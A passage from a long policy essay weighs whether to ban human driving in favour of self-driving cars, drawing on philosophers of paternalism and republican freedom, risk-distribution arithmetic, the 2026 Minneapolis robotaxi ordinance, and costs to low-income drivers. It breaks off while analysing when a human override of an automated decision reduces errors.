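A ban on human driving would apply even to careful drivers who have never hurt anyone. One of them might object that she has the right to risk her own life, that driving is worth doing for its own sake, or that she should not need a company's permission to travel. A patient facing a similar rule in medicine might object that only she may decide what happens to her body. People often make these objections together, but each needs its own reply.

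### Risking one's own life

A woman rides a motorcycle on a desert road, with nobody else for miles. She knows she would be safer in a self-driving car. Mill would let the state warn her and try to persuade her, but not stop her.

Mill explains why with the example of an unsafe bridge. If a man is about to step onto it and there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, so a bystander should warn him and let him decide. He makes exceptions for children and for adults who are delirious or too agitated to think.

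The American philosopher Joel Feinberg based a similar view on rights. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983), he compares a person to an independent country, which governs itself by right, unlike a province, which may do so only as long as the central government allows it. Feinberg thinks people have the same authority over their own lives as a country has over itself, although he admits that its boundaries are obscure and controversial.

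Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg's view protects only choices that are voluntary enough, and that the standard rises with the size and permanence of the danger. A choice can fall short if someone makes it under pressure, in a panic or through a mistake about an important fact. A rider who wrongly believes that she is safer than the machine is making such a mistake. *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes an earlier rule of Feinberg's that also allows the state to intervene temporarily to find out whether a choice is voluntary. The state could therefore make the rider look at the comparative risks before she sets off, but Feinberg would let her go if she still wanted to.

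Conly takes the opposite view in *Against Autonomy*. She argues that people reason badly in predictable ways, that education and incentives often fail to help, and that governments should sometimes remove the harmful option, for instance by banning cigarettes. If a man were about to drink antifreeze, thinking it was a sports drink, most of us would grab his arm even if he refused to believe our warning. Conly thinks many everyday decisions are like this. She finds no clear line between voluntary and involuntary choices, so she judges a restriction by whether it does more good than harm, counting the resentment of the people it restricts as a harm.

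*Against autonomy* (2014), a review of Conly's book, calls this a "means-only" paternalism, because the government would help people reach their own goals rather than choose goals for them. That makes the motorcyclist a hard case for Conly. If the rider only wants to cross the desert, the motorcycle is a bad means and Conly could justify taking it away. If the rider wants to ride a motorcycle, no safer vehicle will do. Conly might answer that the rider also wants to stay alive and only "sort of" knows how dangerous riding is. That answer is more convincing for a beginner than for someone who has ridden for thirty years and seen friends badly hurt.

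The philosopher Gerald Dworkin raises a different difficulty in his review of *Against Autonomy*. The state can tell a reckless driver that it is punishing her for putting other people at risk of death, but the only reason it can give a rider without a helmet is that she failed to respect herself. Dworkin doubts that this is a proper reason to condemn and punish anyone. His objection applies to punishment, and he would still allow taxes, warnings and devices such as the seat belt interlock.

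Arneson rejects any absolute right against paternalism because a very small loss of freedom can sometimes prevent an enormous harm. A seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates how people live both restrict choice for people's own good, but to very different degrees. Arneson's argument is a good reason to accept seat belt laws, but a weaker reason to accept a ban on riding a motorcycle alone, because the ban ends the activity while a seat belt law leaves it largely unchanged. The motorcyclist therefore has a strong objection even if her right is not absolute.

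The same woman has a much weaker objection on a crowded city street, where she endangers other people. Mill says that conduct leaves the "province of liberty" when it creates "a definite risk of damage" to someone else. He adds that such a risk does not always justify interference, so a city would still have to show that a ban would do more good than harm.

Mill's principle also limits which deaths a government may count in favor of a ban. The rough estimate of 26,500 avoidable American deaths a year includes drivers who killed only themselves, and those deaths cannot support a ban. Leaving out every driver would go too far, since other people's mistakes killed many of them. It would reduce the figure to about 13,000 if half of the dead were drivers. Adult passengers who knowingly accept a ride from a human driver have also agreed to the risk, but children haven't.

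Consent could also make human driving acceptable on some shared roads. Mill defends the freedom of adults to join together for any purpose that doesn't harm others. If a group of enthusiasts closed off a mountain road for a morning, a ban would protect only people who had accepted the danger. In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, Müller and Gogoll would ban human drivers only from regular traffic, and they also look for a way to accommodate people who love driving.

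A mandate can also force people to take risks they would rather avoid. Dakota Digital Academy's *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers* lists informed consent and voluntary acceptance among five factors that engineers use to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Robotaxi passengers today choose to risk a software fault, but a commuter with no other way to get to work would have no choice under a ban on human driving. Supporters can reply that she never chose the danger from other human drivers either, and that a ban would remove it. The total risk would fall for most people, but before imposing a ban, a government should check that it would also fall for unusually careful drivers.

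### The value of driving oneself

Some drivers value driving itself more than the right to take risks. Mill imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try court cases and even say prayers. He thought exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss, because it matters what people are like as well as what gets done. In his view, people develop judgment and self-control by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them.

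In *The Moral Argument(s) against Driverless Cars*, Jordan discusses a similar defense of driving by the writer Matthew Crawford. Driving is a skill that takes judgment, including settling with other drivers who should go first, so a driverless car does more than free people from a chore, as a dishwasher does. Jordan accepts that train passengers don't mind being unable to drive the train, but he thinks a skill can be worth keeping even when most people have only a little of it, just as we would not tell children to stop writing poems because a computer writes better ones.

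But a child's bad poem doesn't injure anyone. Jordan's argument shows that a ban would destroy something of value, which a government should count against the ban, but not that pedestrians must accept extra danger so that drivers can practice. Mill himself says that when people pursue their own development by injuring others, they gain it largely "at the expense of the development of other people". He also thinks that having to follow strict rules for the sake of others is good for a person's character.

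Private tracks would preserve only some of the skill of driving. A driver could still practice braking and cornering there, but not the judgment needed to deal with a hesitant cyclist or a confusing junction. She can use that judgment only among other people, where her mistakes can hurt them. The state therefore cannot fully make up for the loss by setting aside places to drive.

How much freedom a passenger loses depends on which decisions the machine takes over. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, use a framework from the traffic psychologist John Michon that divides driving into three levels:

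- Strategic decisions concern whether to travel, where to go, which vehicle to use and which route to take.
- Tactical decisions concern maneuvers, such as overtaking, turning and stopping.
- Operational control is the physical work of steering and pressing the pedals.

A ban on human driving would remove tactical and operational control. It would also remove one strategic choice, driving oneself, but people could still decide where and when to go. For someone who drives only to get places, most of the freedom that matters is strategic.

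Santoni de Sio and Fossa also take the tactical level seriously. How fast someone drives and how much room she leaves a cyclist can express her concern for others, so a machine that makes these decisions for her takes over part of her moral life. Engineers could give some of this back through settings, such as one that lets a passenger have the car pass cyclists at twice the legal minimum distance. Santoni de Sio and Fossa doubt that such indirect control is enough, but it would cover the choices that make other people safer, and most of the choices it left out would be ones that a ban is meant to prevent.

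Automation can also increase freedom, especially for people who cannot drive because of a disability or old age. A car that takes them to work, to a doctor or to see friends gives them choices that other people already have. Drivers would gain free time during their journeys and perhaps more choice about where to live. Fossa (2022) points out in *Autonomy and Automation* that these benefits require full automation. A car that needs its occupant to take over in difficult moments is little use to someone who cannot drive, and even a capable driver cannot work or sleep in it. Full automation would therefore do more to help people live as they choose, even though partial automation better protects their control over driving.

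A designer who must decide what kind of car to build faces a real conflict between the freedom of people who want to drive and that of people who cannot, but the conflict is less serious for a legislature. A blind woman gains freedom when the state permits robotaxis, and she keeps it if her neighbor still drives. Banning human driving would help her further only if it improved the service or made the streets safer for her. Her freedom is a strong argument for permitting driverless cars and not requiring a licensed driver in them, but a much weaker one for banning human driving.

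Alex Roy, who founded the Human Driving Association, makes the opposing demand in The Drive's *This Is the Human Driving Manifesto*. He wants a steering wheel in every vehicle, harder license tests with periodic retesting, and a constitutional amendment that creates a right to drive. He does not ask for a right to endanger others, and he favors what he calls parallel automation, in which a person drives and the machine stops her from making dangerous mistakes. He opposes series automation, in which the machine temporarily takes the driver's place.

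If parallel automation worked as well as Roy hopes, it would answer most of the argument from third-party risk and still let people drive. But Waymo's record can't show that it does, because Waymo's data comes from cars without a human driver. Roy is also unclear about what should happen if driverless cars proved safer than parallel automation. He writes that human freedom must come first even then, but the manifesto's first point defends freedom of movement only by means that don't infringe on other people's safety. His demand for steering wheels also goes beyond protecting drivers, since it would apply to cars built for people who can't use one.

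### Needing someone else's permission to move

Roy calls driving "a privilege, not a right" and proposes an amendment that would make it a right. In Feinberg's terms, the amendment would turn a permission that the state can withdraw into an authority that it must respect. Someone who takes no pleasure in driving might still want this protection, because without a car of her own to drive, she could travel only as long as someone else let her.

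The philosopher Philip Pettit explains in *Republicanism* (1997) why this could make her less free. He argues that a person is unfree when someone else has unchecked power to interfere with her choices, even if they never use it. He draws on the old example of a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave must still stay in the master's favor, because the master could change his mind at any time. Pettit calls this kind of power domination. A law can restrict people without dominating them if they can control and challenge it, so a speed limit passed by an accountable legislature need not make drivers unfree in this sense.

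In a city where everyone traveled by robotaxi, an operating company could have this kind of power. It might treat every passenger well for years and still be able to close the account of a journalist who criticized it. Officials might be able to have it stop every car on its way to a demonstration. A passenger who knew this might keep her complaints to herself, even if the company had never punished anyone. The police can stop a person in an ordinary car too, but they have to find her first, and they would have to stop thousands of cars one at a time.

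Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, observes that a driver can ignore a navigation app, whereas a self-driving car both chooses the route and follows it. A company could use this control to send passengers past shops that paid for advertising. Fossa calls such small intrusions "algorithmic micro-domination", a term he borrows from the philosopher John Danaher. He suggests letting passengers set their own criteria for routes, but notes that their wishes can change along the way. Someone who usually avoids a neighborhood may want to go straight through it on an emergency trip to the hospital. She would need to be able to change the route during the ride, which she could do without steering the car.

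Location records also give a company or state power over people after the journey, because they can show who visited a clinic, a union office or a lover. Jordan thinks strict and properly enforced data protection laws could deal with this, and compares the cars to smart televisions, which also collect information about their users. But under a ban on human driving, many people could not do without the cars, whereas they can do without a smart television. Clicking "I agree" would therefore be meaningful consent only if passengers could refuse the data collection and still get the same ride at the same price.

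The table below sets out protections that would put checks on each of these powers.

| Power | Possible abuse | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing rides | A company closes a critic's account | A duty to serve everyone, with written reasons for any refusal and a quick appeal to an independent body |
| Stopping a car remotely | Officials halt cars going to a protest | A court order except in emergencies, a public record of each stop, and a way for passengers to get out safely |
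| Choosing the route | A company sends cars past its advertisers | A passenger's right to change the route, and no paid detours without her consent |
| Keeping location records | Police or advertisers trace visits to a clinic | Early deletion, a warrant for police access, and no penalty for refusing other uses |

American law already has models for some of these. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after a crash without a hearing on whether he might be liable. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that the police generally need a warrant to get a long record of a phone's past locations from the phone company. But these rulings limit governments and would not stop a robotaxi company from dropping a customer or using her trips to sell advertising, so a legislature would have to pass new rules before it banned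 human driving. On Pettit's view, a promise in the company's privacy policy would not be enough, because the company could change the policy.

Roy also proposes a technical protection, which is to make all data services optional and every vehicle able to run without a communications network. A car that needs no network is hard for anyone to shut down remotely, which may reassure people who don't trust courts or legislatures, but it would also be harder to stop if its software were dangerous. Roy's demand that companies make passenger data anonymous offers less protection than it seems to, because a regular morning trip from the same house to the same office is enough to identify a passenger.

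Supporters of a ban can point out that many people already depend on someone else's goodwill to travel. A man who cannot see well enough to drive may rely on lifts from his brother, who can refuse whenever he likes. A robotaxi service with a legal duty to carry him would make him more independent. Pettit's argument is therefore a reason to keep people's main alternative to the service until they have enforceable rights against whoever runs it, but not a reason to keep automated cars off the road. Residents would also need a say in whether to adopt such a system. Santoni de Sio and Fossa cite a warning from the sociologist David Collingridge about road planners who asked citizens where a new road should go, but not whether they needed it.

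### Patients and doctors

In medicine, the patient has the best claim to control. Dworkin notes in his review that competent patients have an absolute right to decide whether and how to be treated, even against their own health interests. Jehovah's Witnesses may refuse blood transfusions that would save their lives, and cancer patients may refuse chemotherapy because they want to have children. Feinberg's comparison of a person to an independent country fits these cases better than it fits driving, because if a person is sovereign over anything, it is her own body.

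A more accurate machine doesn't weaken this right. A program might correctly estimate that chemotherapy would raise a woman's chance of surviving five years from 80 to 88 percent and would probably leave her infertile. That estimate doesn't show that the extra eight percentage points are worth more to her than having children, and a more accurate one wouldn't either.

Conly would reply that patients often misjudge what will make their lives go well. A very good program might even correctly predict that most women who refuse this treatment regret it ten years later. Arneson explains why that would not persuade Feinberg, using the example of young people who start smoking although they know older smokers usually wish they hadn't. For Feinberg, later regret doesn't make the earlier choice any less voluntary, and the person choosing now has authority over her own future. A doctor should tell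 the patient about the prediction, because she may change her mind. If she doesn't, the treatment still requires her consent. Her right to refuse is limited when refusing endangers others, as in an epidemic, and someone else must decide for her if she is unconscious.

A doctor's professional discretion is different, because she makes decisions about other people's bodies. She has this power for her patients' benefit, so she has no personal right to keep it if the state limits it to protect them. Mill treats selling goods to the public as a "social act" that society may regulate in principle, and the same reasoning applies to selling medical care. A patient has no duty to accept a worse operation so that a surgeon can enjoy using her skill, even if she loves operating as much as a driver loves driving.

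Conly's defense of prescriptions further weakens the doctor's position. According to Conly, patients need a doctor's approval to buy many drugs because most of them can't judge the medical facts well enough. If a program became more accurate than doctors about those facts, the same argument would favor requiring the program's approval and would no longer justify letting the doctor overrule it.

Doctors have two good replies. One is that discretion protects patients, because a doctor may have information the program lacks, such as that a confused old man will never remember to take a pill four times a day. This reply holds only if doctors who overrule programs prevent more harm than they cause. The other reply concerns conscience. It is easier to justify stopping a doctor from blocking a treatment than forcing her to carry out one she believes will injure someone. The law could respect her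 conscience by letting a colleague take over. A benefits official could also appeal to conscience, but her discretion, like the doctor's, exists for other people's sake, even if applicants have a separate claim to a human decision.

A ban on doctors reading scans would still limit the patient's choice. Mill objects to laws that keep people from buying things, such as restrictions on the sale of poisons, because they limit the buyer's freedom, not the seller's. He recommends a warning label for poisons and opposes requiring a medical certificate for every sale. The equivalent for scans would be to tell the patient how often doctors and the program make mistakes and let her choose.

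A patient's right to refuse treatment does not entitle her to choose who or what reads her scan at public expense. Hospitals already decide which scanners and laboratories to use, and a public hospital could reasonably decline to pay for a doctor's reading if it is less accurate. It is harder to defend forbidding a willing doctor to read the scan for an informed patient who pays for it herself, because the rule would protect her only from her own choice. But allowing private readings would leave poorer patients with fewer options than richer ones, and Mill recognized that for anyone who cannot afford the higher price, "every increase of cost is a prohibition".

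## Who gains and who pays

Poorer people could lose choices in transport as well as in health care. A ban on human driving might reduce total expected harm but leave some people stranded, out of work or in more danger than before.

### Safer than the average driver, but not than most drivers

Suppose one driver in ten has five times the average crash risk. The other nine must then have about 0.56 times the average, because 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56 is about 1. A machine with 0.8 times the average risk is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than 90 percent of drivers. A careful driver who switches to it raises her crash risk by over 40 percent.

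Sparrow and Howard would accept this trade, though they admit that well-informed, careful drivers would presumably not want to travel in such a machine. They argue that every transport policy puts somebody at risk, and that waiting for the machine to match the best drivers would endanger many people to protect a few.

But a state can move only some drivers to the machine. The table below shows the average crash risk under three rules, with today's average set at 1 and everyone driving the same distance.

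| Who must use the machine | Machine at 0.8 | Machine at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the dangerous tenth | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Everyone | 0.80 | 0.05 |

If the machine's risk is 0.8 and the state can identify the dangerous drivers, even a utilitarian should oppose a ban for everyone. If the state found only half of those drivers and restricted nobody else, the average risk would be 0.79, slightly lower than the 0.8 under a full ban.

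If the machine's crash risk is 0.05, the full ban is far better, and a careful driver who switches cuts her car's risk by 91 percent. Waymo's cars seem closer to this machine, because they had 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than the average driver and, by the rough estimate given earlier, 89 percent fewer than drivers who are sober, alert and rested.

A careful driver's safety also depends on other people's driving. If half of her danger comes from her own mistakes and half from other drivers', her risk today is 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.78. If she alone switched to the machine, whose risk is 0.8, her total risk would rise to 0.9, but if everyone switched, it would be 0.8, almost the same as today. She therefore has a better reason to object to switching first than to a rule that applies to everyone.

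### Fewer deaths, but more of them on foot

In a hypothetical city of a million people, 100 people die on the roads each year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot. Everyone walks about the same amount, and 700,000 people also travel by car. The city could replace human drivers with a fast machine that protects its passengers very well but is worse than people at detecting pedestrians. Total deaths would fall to 40, but pedestrian deaths would rise to 30. A more cautious machine would brake hard whenever someone might step into the road, which would save pedestrians but cause more crashes between cars.

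| | Human drivers | Fast machine | Cautious machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on foot | 20 | 30 | 18 |
| Deaths in cars | 80 | 10 | 24 |
| Total deaths | 100 | 40 | 42 |
| Yearly risk for someone who walks and uses cars | 134 in a million | 44 in a million | 52 in a million |
| Yearly risk for someone who only walks | 20 in a million | 30 in a million | 18 in a million |

If only the total matters, the city should choose the fast machine. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* objects that, by this reasoning, one person's disadvantage "can always be justified by a sufficiently large advantage" to someone else. The same reasoning also makes no moral distinction between people accepting a danger themselves for some gain and imposing it on others.

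A stricter test is that nobody may end up worse off. The fast machine fails this test, but it leaves fewer people worse off than one might expect from the ten extra pedestrian deaths. Most pedestrians in this city also use cars, and their total risk falls by two-thirds. The 300,000 people who only walk are worse off, and they account for three of the ten extra deaths. Their share would be larger if they walked more than other people, as people without cars probably do. The cautious machine passes because it lowers everyone's risk.

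The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon is known for a third approach, which compares people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. If the city adopted the fast machine, someone who only walks could complain of an extra risk of 10 in a million. If it kept human drivers, a car user could complain of missing a reduction of 90 in a million. The car user has the stronger complaint, so the city may switch. In the choice between the two machines, the person who only walks has the stronger complaint. The fast machine adds 12 in a million to that person's risk compared with the cautious one, while the cautious one adds only 8 in a million to a car user's risk. The city should therefore choose the cautious machine, although two more people will die each year than with the fast one.

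This reasoning measures complaints by the risk each person faces in advance. If we measure them by outcome instead, a passenger who dies and a pedestrian who dies have equally strong complaints, so comparing people one at a time produces a tie.

The city could also ask the winners to compensate the losers. Suppose it values a death at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use. An extra risk of 10 in a million is then a loss of $100 a year for each person who only walks, or $30 million in total. Each car user gains $900 a year and could cover that total by paying $43. Economists often ask only whether the winners could pay, but if compensation is what justifies the extra danger to pedestrians, the city has to actually collect it. The money would be better spent on safer crossings and lower speeds than on checks, because checks would not help the pedestrians who are killed.

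If engineers can build something like the cautious machine, the choice between these tests makes a difference of two deaths a year, where there were 100 before. The choice matters much more if the fast machine is the only one available.

### A right not to be put at risk

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the view that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but he allows an exception if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Ordinary driving can meet both conditions because everyone shares in its benefits. Bhargava and Berkey cite Hansson as one of several philosophers who share the common assumption that driving is a clear case of permissible risk.

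The fast machine doesn't meet the criteria for people who only walk, unless they gain something else from it. On the figures above, they would benefit overall if it made buses and taxis cheaper and this was worth more than $100 a year to them.

Hansson's criteria could also count against human drivers once machines can drive more safely. A pedestrian is better off in a city with human drivers than in one with no vehicles, but worse off than in one with safer vehicles. The criteria support a ban on human driving only if the comparison with safer vehicles is the right one, and it probably is when those vehicles are available.

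Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that experts sometimes get their estimates wrong, and that for everyone else this possibility may be the largest part of the risk. A pedestrian who hears that a machine is 95 percent safer cannot check the benchmark herself, so she can reasonably want independent checks on the figure before the city acts on it.

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen accept that automated cars must be at least as safe overall as human drivers, but say this is not enough. They imagine a fleet that halves total deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who wrote that a car may not be acceptable if it saves 1,000 occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians, even though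 900 fewer people die.

A 2020 European Commission report recommends that automated cars not increase the harm to any category of road user, even if total harm falls, and that they help to correct existing inequalities in risk. A German ethics commission ruled out shifting harm onto people who don't benefit from the automation, though it left some room for reducing the number of innocent victims in an unavoidable crash.

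Koopman and Widen propose a rule for such crashes. Once a car is likely to hurt someone, it may brake or steer to reduce the harm, but it may not endanger anyone not already in its path. It could not swerve away from a tree and into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They concede that rules like this may keep the technology from saving as many lives as it could.

They add that a good average doesn't excuse a particular failure, just as saving a thousand people doesn't give someone the right to kill one. They would apply the same standard to a machine and hold its manufacturer responsible for its failures. This argument is convincing about what a company owes its victims, but it doesn't show that a city should keep human drivers, who crash more often.

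The main drawback of their approach is delay. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that a low tolerance for crashes by driverless cars may hold back systems that would greatly reduce the danger. In the imaginary city, keeping the fast machine off the roads for a year while engineers improved it would save ten pedestrians, but 70 more people would die in cars. It might be fairer to let the machine operate at lower speeds near crossings, with a deadline for fixing it.

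A rule that no group may lose is also hard to apply. Koopman and Widen's list of groups to protect includes road workers, children, older people, cyclists and people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing. If a regulator tested twenty unrelated groups that were all as safe as before, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm for each, it would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one that seemed worse off. The regulator should therefore choose the groups before it sees the data, and look for a physical cause, such as a sensor that misses reflective vests, before it concludes that a group is worse off.

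Part of Koopman and Widen's case has weakened since they wrote. At the time, robotaxi companies had driven perhaps one to three million miles each, too few to judge net risk with much confidence. Waymo has now driven 271 million. Koopman and Widen also cite research finding that people would tolerate a machine four or five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept only one that was a hundred times as safe. Waymo's record on serious injuries is about twenty times as good as a human driver's. But that research measured what the public will accept, which doesn't settle whether a risk is fair.

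### Who has gained so far

*Driverless cars are a progressive cause* (O'Malley, 2026) cites Waymo's figures of 93 percent fewer crashes with pedestrians and 86 percent fewer with cyclists for its cars. Pedestrians and cyclists therefore seem to be among those who gain most.

These averages could still hide a group that the sensors detect less well. In 2023, the Irish Examiner's *Self-driving cars raise issue of AI ethics as well as road safety* reported that driverless cars seemed less reliable at detecting pedestrians with darker skin, and mentioned a study that attributed this to training the software in places where most pedestrians were light-skinned. The software has gone through several generations since then, so the report is weak evidence about the cars of 2026.

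The average limits how bad the problem could be. If crashes with pedestrians have fallen by 93 percent, 7 percent remain. Even if all of those hit members of one group, that group would be worse off only if it made up less than 7 percent of the pedestrians human drivers hit. So if Waymo's figure is right, any large group, such as older people or Black pedestrians in most big cities, must be safer than before.

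Small groups, such as wheelchair users, road workers and children at school buses, could be in more danger even if the average doesn't show it. MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026) notes that some cities have reported Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, which makes Koopman and Widen's example more plausible. For these groups, a city would need tests on a closed course, with dummies of different sizes, skin tones and clothing, because waiting for enough crashes would take far too long.

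The gain to pedestrians also depends on what the robotaxis replace. Waymo's cars have 18 percent as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, so 100 robotaxi miles reduce injuries only if they replace more than 18 miles of human driving. Suppose 50 of the 100 miles carry passengers, and 15 of those replace bus rides, walks or trips that nobody would have made. The robotaxis then replace 35 human miles and prevent as many crashes as 17 miles of human driving would cause, compared with 82 if they replaced every mile. This calculation slightly understates the benefit because the taxis they replace also drive empty, but it shows that extra traffic could cancel most of it.

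Some of the extra traffic would be a benefit. Sparrow and Howard cite an estimate that travel by older people, people with disabilities and others without a license could add up to 14 percent to the miles people travel by car. At a public hearing in September 2026, Justin Salisbury, a blind Minneapolis resident, told the city council that drivers sometimes cancel his rides suddenly and that he wonders whether his disability is the reason. He also said that poor transportation often keeps disabled people from getting the jobs they need (MPR News, *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations*, 2026). A robotaxi would not turn him away because of a guide dog. Some disabled people would still lose something if human drivers disappeared, because a robotaxi wouldn't help a frail passenger down her front steps as a good driver does.

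O'Malley expects rural people to gain too. The driver is the most expensive part of running a bus, so a village with a handful of buses a day might have several an hour if the buses drove themselves. This is a forecast, and for now robotaxis serve mapped areas of large cities. A national ban on human driving would apply to villages long before self-driving buses were available there.

### The drivers of Minneapolis

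The most obvious losers are people who drive for a living. The Minneapolis council tried to protect them with the safety-monitor ordinance proposed in September 2026. Companies would have had to pay the monitors at least the minimum wage and get a license from the city. Rogelberg reported that no other American city had proposed anything like it.

Several drivers spoke at the hearing, including Abdurshad Mohammed, who drives for Uber and Lyft and said his earnings pay for his family's rent, groceries and gas. Council member Jamal Osman argued that drivers spend their money in the city, while the money from Waymo rides goes "back to Silicon Valley". Robin Wonsley, one of the ordinance's authors, said the city needed some rules in place before the companies arrived. The ordinance would not have taken effect until October 2027, which would have given the council a year to study the cars and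 adjust the rules.

The council approved the ordinance on October 1, and Mayor Frey explained his veto on television the next day (Longworth, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*, 2026). His spokesperson had called the ordinance "a back door ban" that would invite the state to overrule the city (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*, 2026). Frey wanted the state to take the lead, but legislators had failed to agree that spring. One bill, which would have required a human operator while the state worked out its policy, stalled in a House committee (KAXE, *Self-driving car regulations stall in Minnesota House committee*, 2026).

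After the attempt to override the veto failed, Wonsley promised to try again. MPR News reported that Waymo was still testing its cars in Minneapolis with people behind the wheel and had not taken any paying customers there. The council was therefore trying to prevent job losses that had not yet begun.

If Frey and Waymo were right that the ordinance amounted to a ban, it would have kept human drivers on the road. Suppose that 1,000 full-time drivers each cover 40,000 miles a year. Waymo's figures imply that robotaxis driving the same 40 million miles would have about 124 fewer injury crashes a year, eight of them serious. The lower rates that Teoh and colleagues found imply about 48 fewer injury crashes. Both estimates assume that professional drivers crash as often as other people and that robotaxis do as well in a Minnesota winter as in Phoenix, so the true number may well be smaller. But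 if it is anywhere near this range, protecting the jobs in this way means that dozens more people get hurt each year.

The drivers do have a case if we compare complaints one at a time, because a driver who loses $30,000 a year has a much stronger complaint than a passenger or pedestrian whose yearly risk of injury rises slightly. Many drivers have also put years of work and savings into their cars. Irish Examiner similarly points out that the claim that AI will give "us" a better balance between work and life won't be true of people who lose their jobs unless someone retrains or pays them.

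However, a city can replace a driver's lost income, unlike a pedestrian's life. A levy of 15 cents on each of those 40 million robotaxi miles would raise $30 million in five years. That would pay each of the 1,000 drivers half of a $30,000 income for two years, and the money would stay in Minneapolis, which partly answers Osman. The payments would not make up for everything drivers lose, especially older drivers who can't easily find other work. But the levy would spread the cost among people who benefit from cheap rides, whereas keeping human drivers puts the burden on whoever is in the next crash.

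Keeping a less safe system is therefore an unfair way to protect incomes, provided that the city pays. If it permits the robotaxis and only talks about retraining, the drivers will lose income so that everyone else can be safer. In September 2026, Britain's GMB union took a more moderate position than Minneapolis, asking for a slower introduction of robotaxis to allow time to plan for taxi drivers. O'Malley agrees that governments should soften the disruption but doesn't think it justifies slowing down, since people would die in the meantime.

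Competition alone will probably leave drivers some time to adjust. Rogelberg cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that robotaxis will have about 8 percent of the American rideshare market in 2030. A ban on human driving would remove that time and also put bus, truck and delivery drivers out of work. A government would owe drivers displaced by a ban more than it owes those who lose out to a competitor, because the government itself would be forbidding their work.

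### The price of giving up an old car

The simple argument for removing human control assumes that using a self-driving car costs about as much as driving yourself. For people with old cars, this may be the hardest condition to meet.

At $10 million a death, preventing the estimated 26,500 avoidable deaths in 3,026 billion miles of American driving would be worth about 9 cents a mile. A safer ride could reasonably cost that much more, or roughly $1,050 a year for someone who drives 12,000 miles. The figure would be higher if it included prevented injuries and lower if it left out drivers who killed only themselves.

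Suppose a cleaner drives an old car 10,000 miles a year for 40 cents a mile, including repairs and insurance. If robotaxi rides cost $1 a mile, a ban on human driving would cost her $6,000 a year. If everyone were in her position, the ban would cost nearly $70 million for each death it prevented. A richer commuter driving the same distance in a new car that costs 90 cents a mile would lose only $1,000 a year. At these prices, the ban would be roughly worth its cost for the commuter but nowhere near worth it for the cleaner.

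Subsidies could close the gap in access to automated vehicles, and Sparrow and Howard suggest that governments consider subsidizing shared rides in them. A discount for everyone would give most of the money to people who can already pay and would encourage extra trips. Credits for people with low incomes would cost less and would reach low-paid workers such as cleaners. The credits would have to rise with the distance to work, since people who cannot afford to live near their jobs often have the longest journeys.

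In a buyback, the state would pay people to hand in their cars. If the cleaner's car would sell for $4,000, that sum would cover her extra costs for only eight months. She would lose cheap travel, which is worth far more to her than the car's market price. A fair buyback would instead offer several years of ride credits. It should also stay voluntary wherever robotaxis don't operate.

A ban on new sales alone, which Bhargava and Berkey favor, is slow because it lets people keep the cars they have. Sparrow and Howard cite an average age of 11.4 years for American cars. If dealers sold the same number each year and every car lasted equally long, cars would last about 23 years, and more than half would still have human drivers ten years after the ban. The delay would mean about 300,000 more deaths than an overnight switch. No country could switch that fast, though. Waymo, for example, has about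 4,000 cars, while Americans have 298 million registered vehicles.

A ban on selling new human-driven cars could also make used ones more expensive, which would help people who own one and hurt people who need to buy one. Owners would also keep them longer, so poorer people might drive aging cars without modern brakes while richer people rode in the safest vehicles.

Sparrow and Howard suggest banning manual driving only in cars that can drive themselves. This would first restrict people who can afford new cars, and it would not affect the cleaner. But it would give people who love driving a reason to buy cars without the safer system, so it would probably have to be combined with a rule for new cars.

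A city could also ban human driving only in one zone, such as its center. It could choose an area where robotaxis already run at all hours and compare injuries there with injuries in similar districts nearby. People who live in the center would get safer streets. Much of the cost would fall on people who drive in from places with poor transit, like a cleaner whose shift starts at 5 a.m. She could park at the edge of the zone, but two $3 rides on each of 250 working days would cost her $1,500 a year.

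The city could cover that cost by making the last part of her trip free. It would also have to guarantee a short wait, because she could lose her job if the service were unreliable. O'Malley observes that people keep a car partly because they can't trust a bus to be there when they need it, even for a trip at four in the morning that they may never make. Before the zone opened, the city could test the service by asking people with early shifts to use it for a few months while they were still allowed to drive.

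## Whether people should keep the power to override

A ban on human operation is hard to justify if a milder rule would work as well. The most common compromise lets the machine decide and a person overrule it. This is not necessarily as safe as the machine alone, because the person may overrule correct decisions as well as mistakes.

### When an override reduces errors

Suppose a program decides 100 benefits claims and gets 5 wrong. A reviewer reads every claim and may change any decision. She corrects 2 of the errors but also overturns 4 correct decisions. That leaves 5 − 2 + 4 = 7 errors, two more than the program made alone. She overturned only about 4 percent of the correct decisions, but the program had made 19 times as many correct decisions as errors.

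More generally, let e be the program's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its correct decisions that she spoils. The error rate after her review is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

The reviewer's power to override reduces errors only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, which means ec must be greater than (1 − e)s. In the table below, she always corrects 40 percent of errors and spoils 4.2 percent of correct decisions, and only the program changes.

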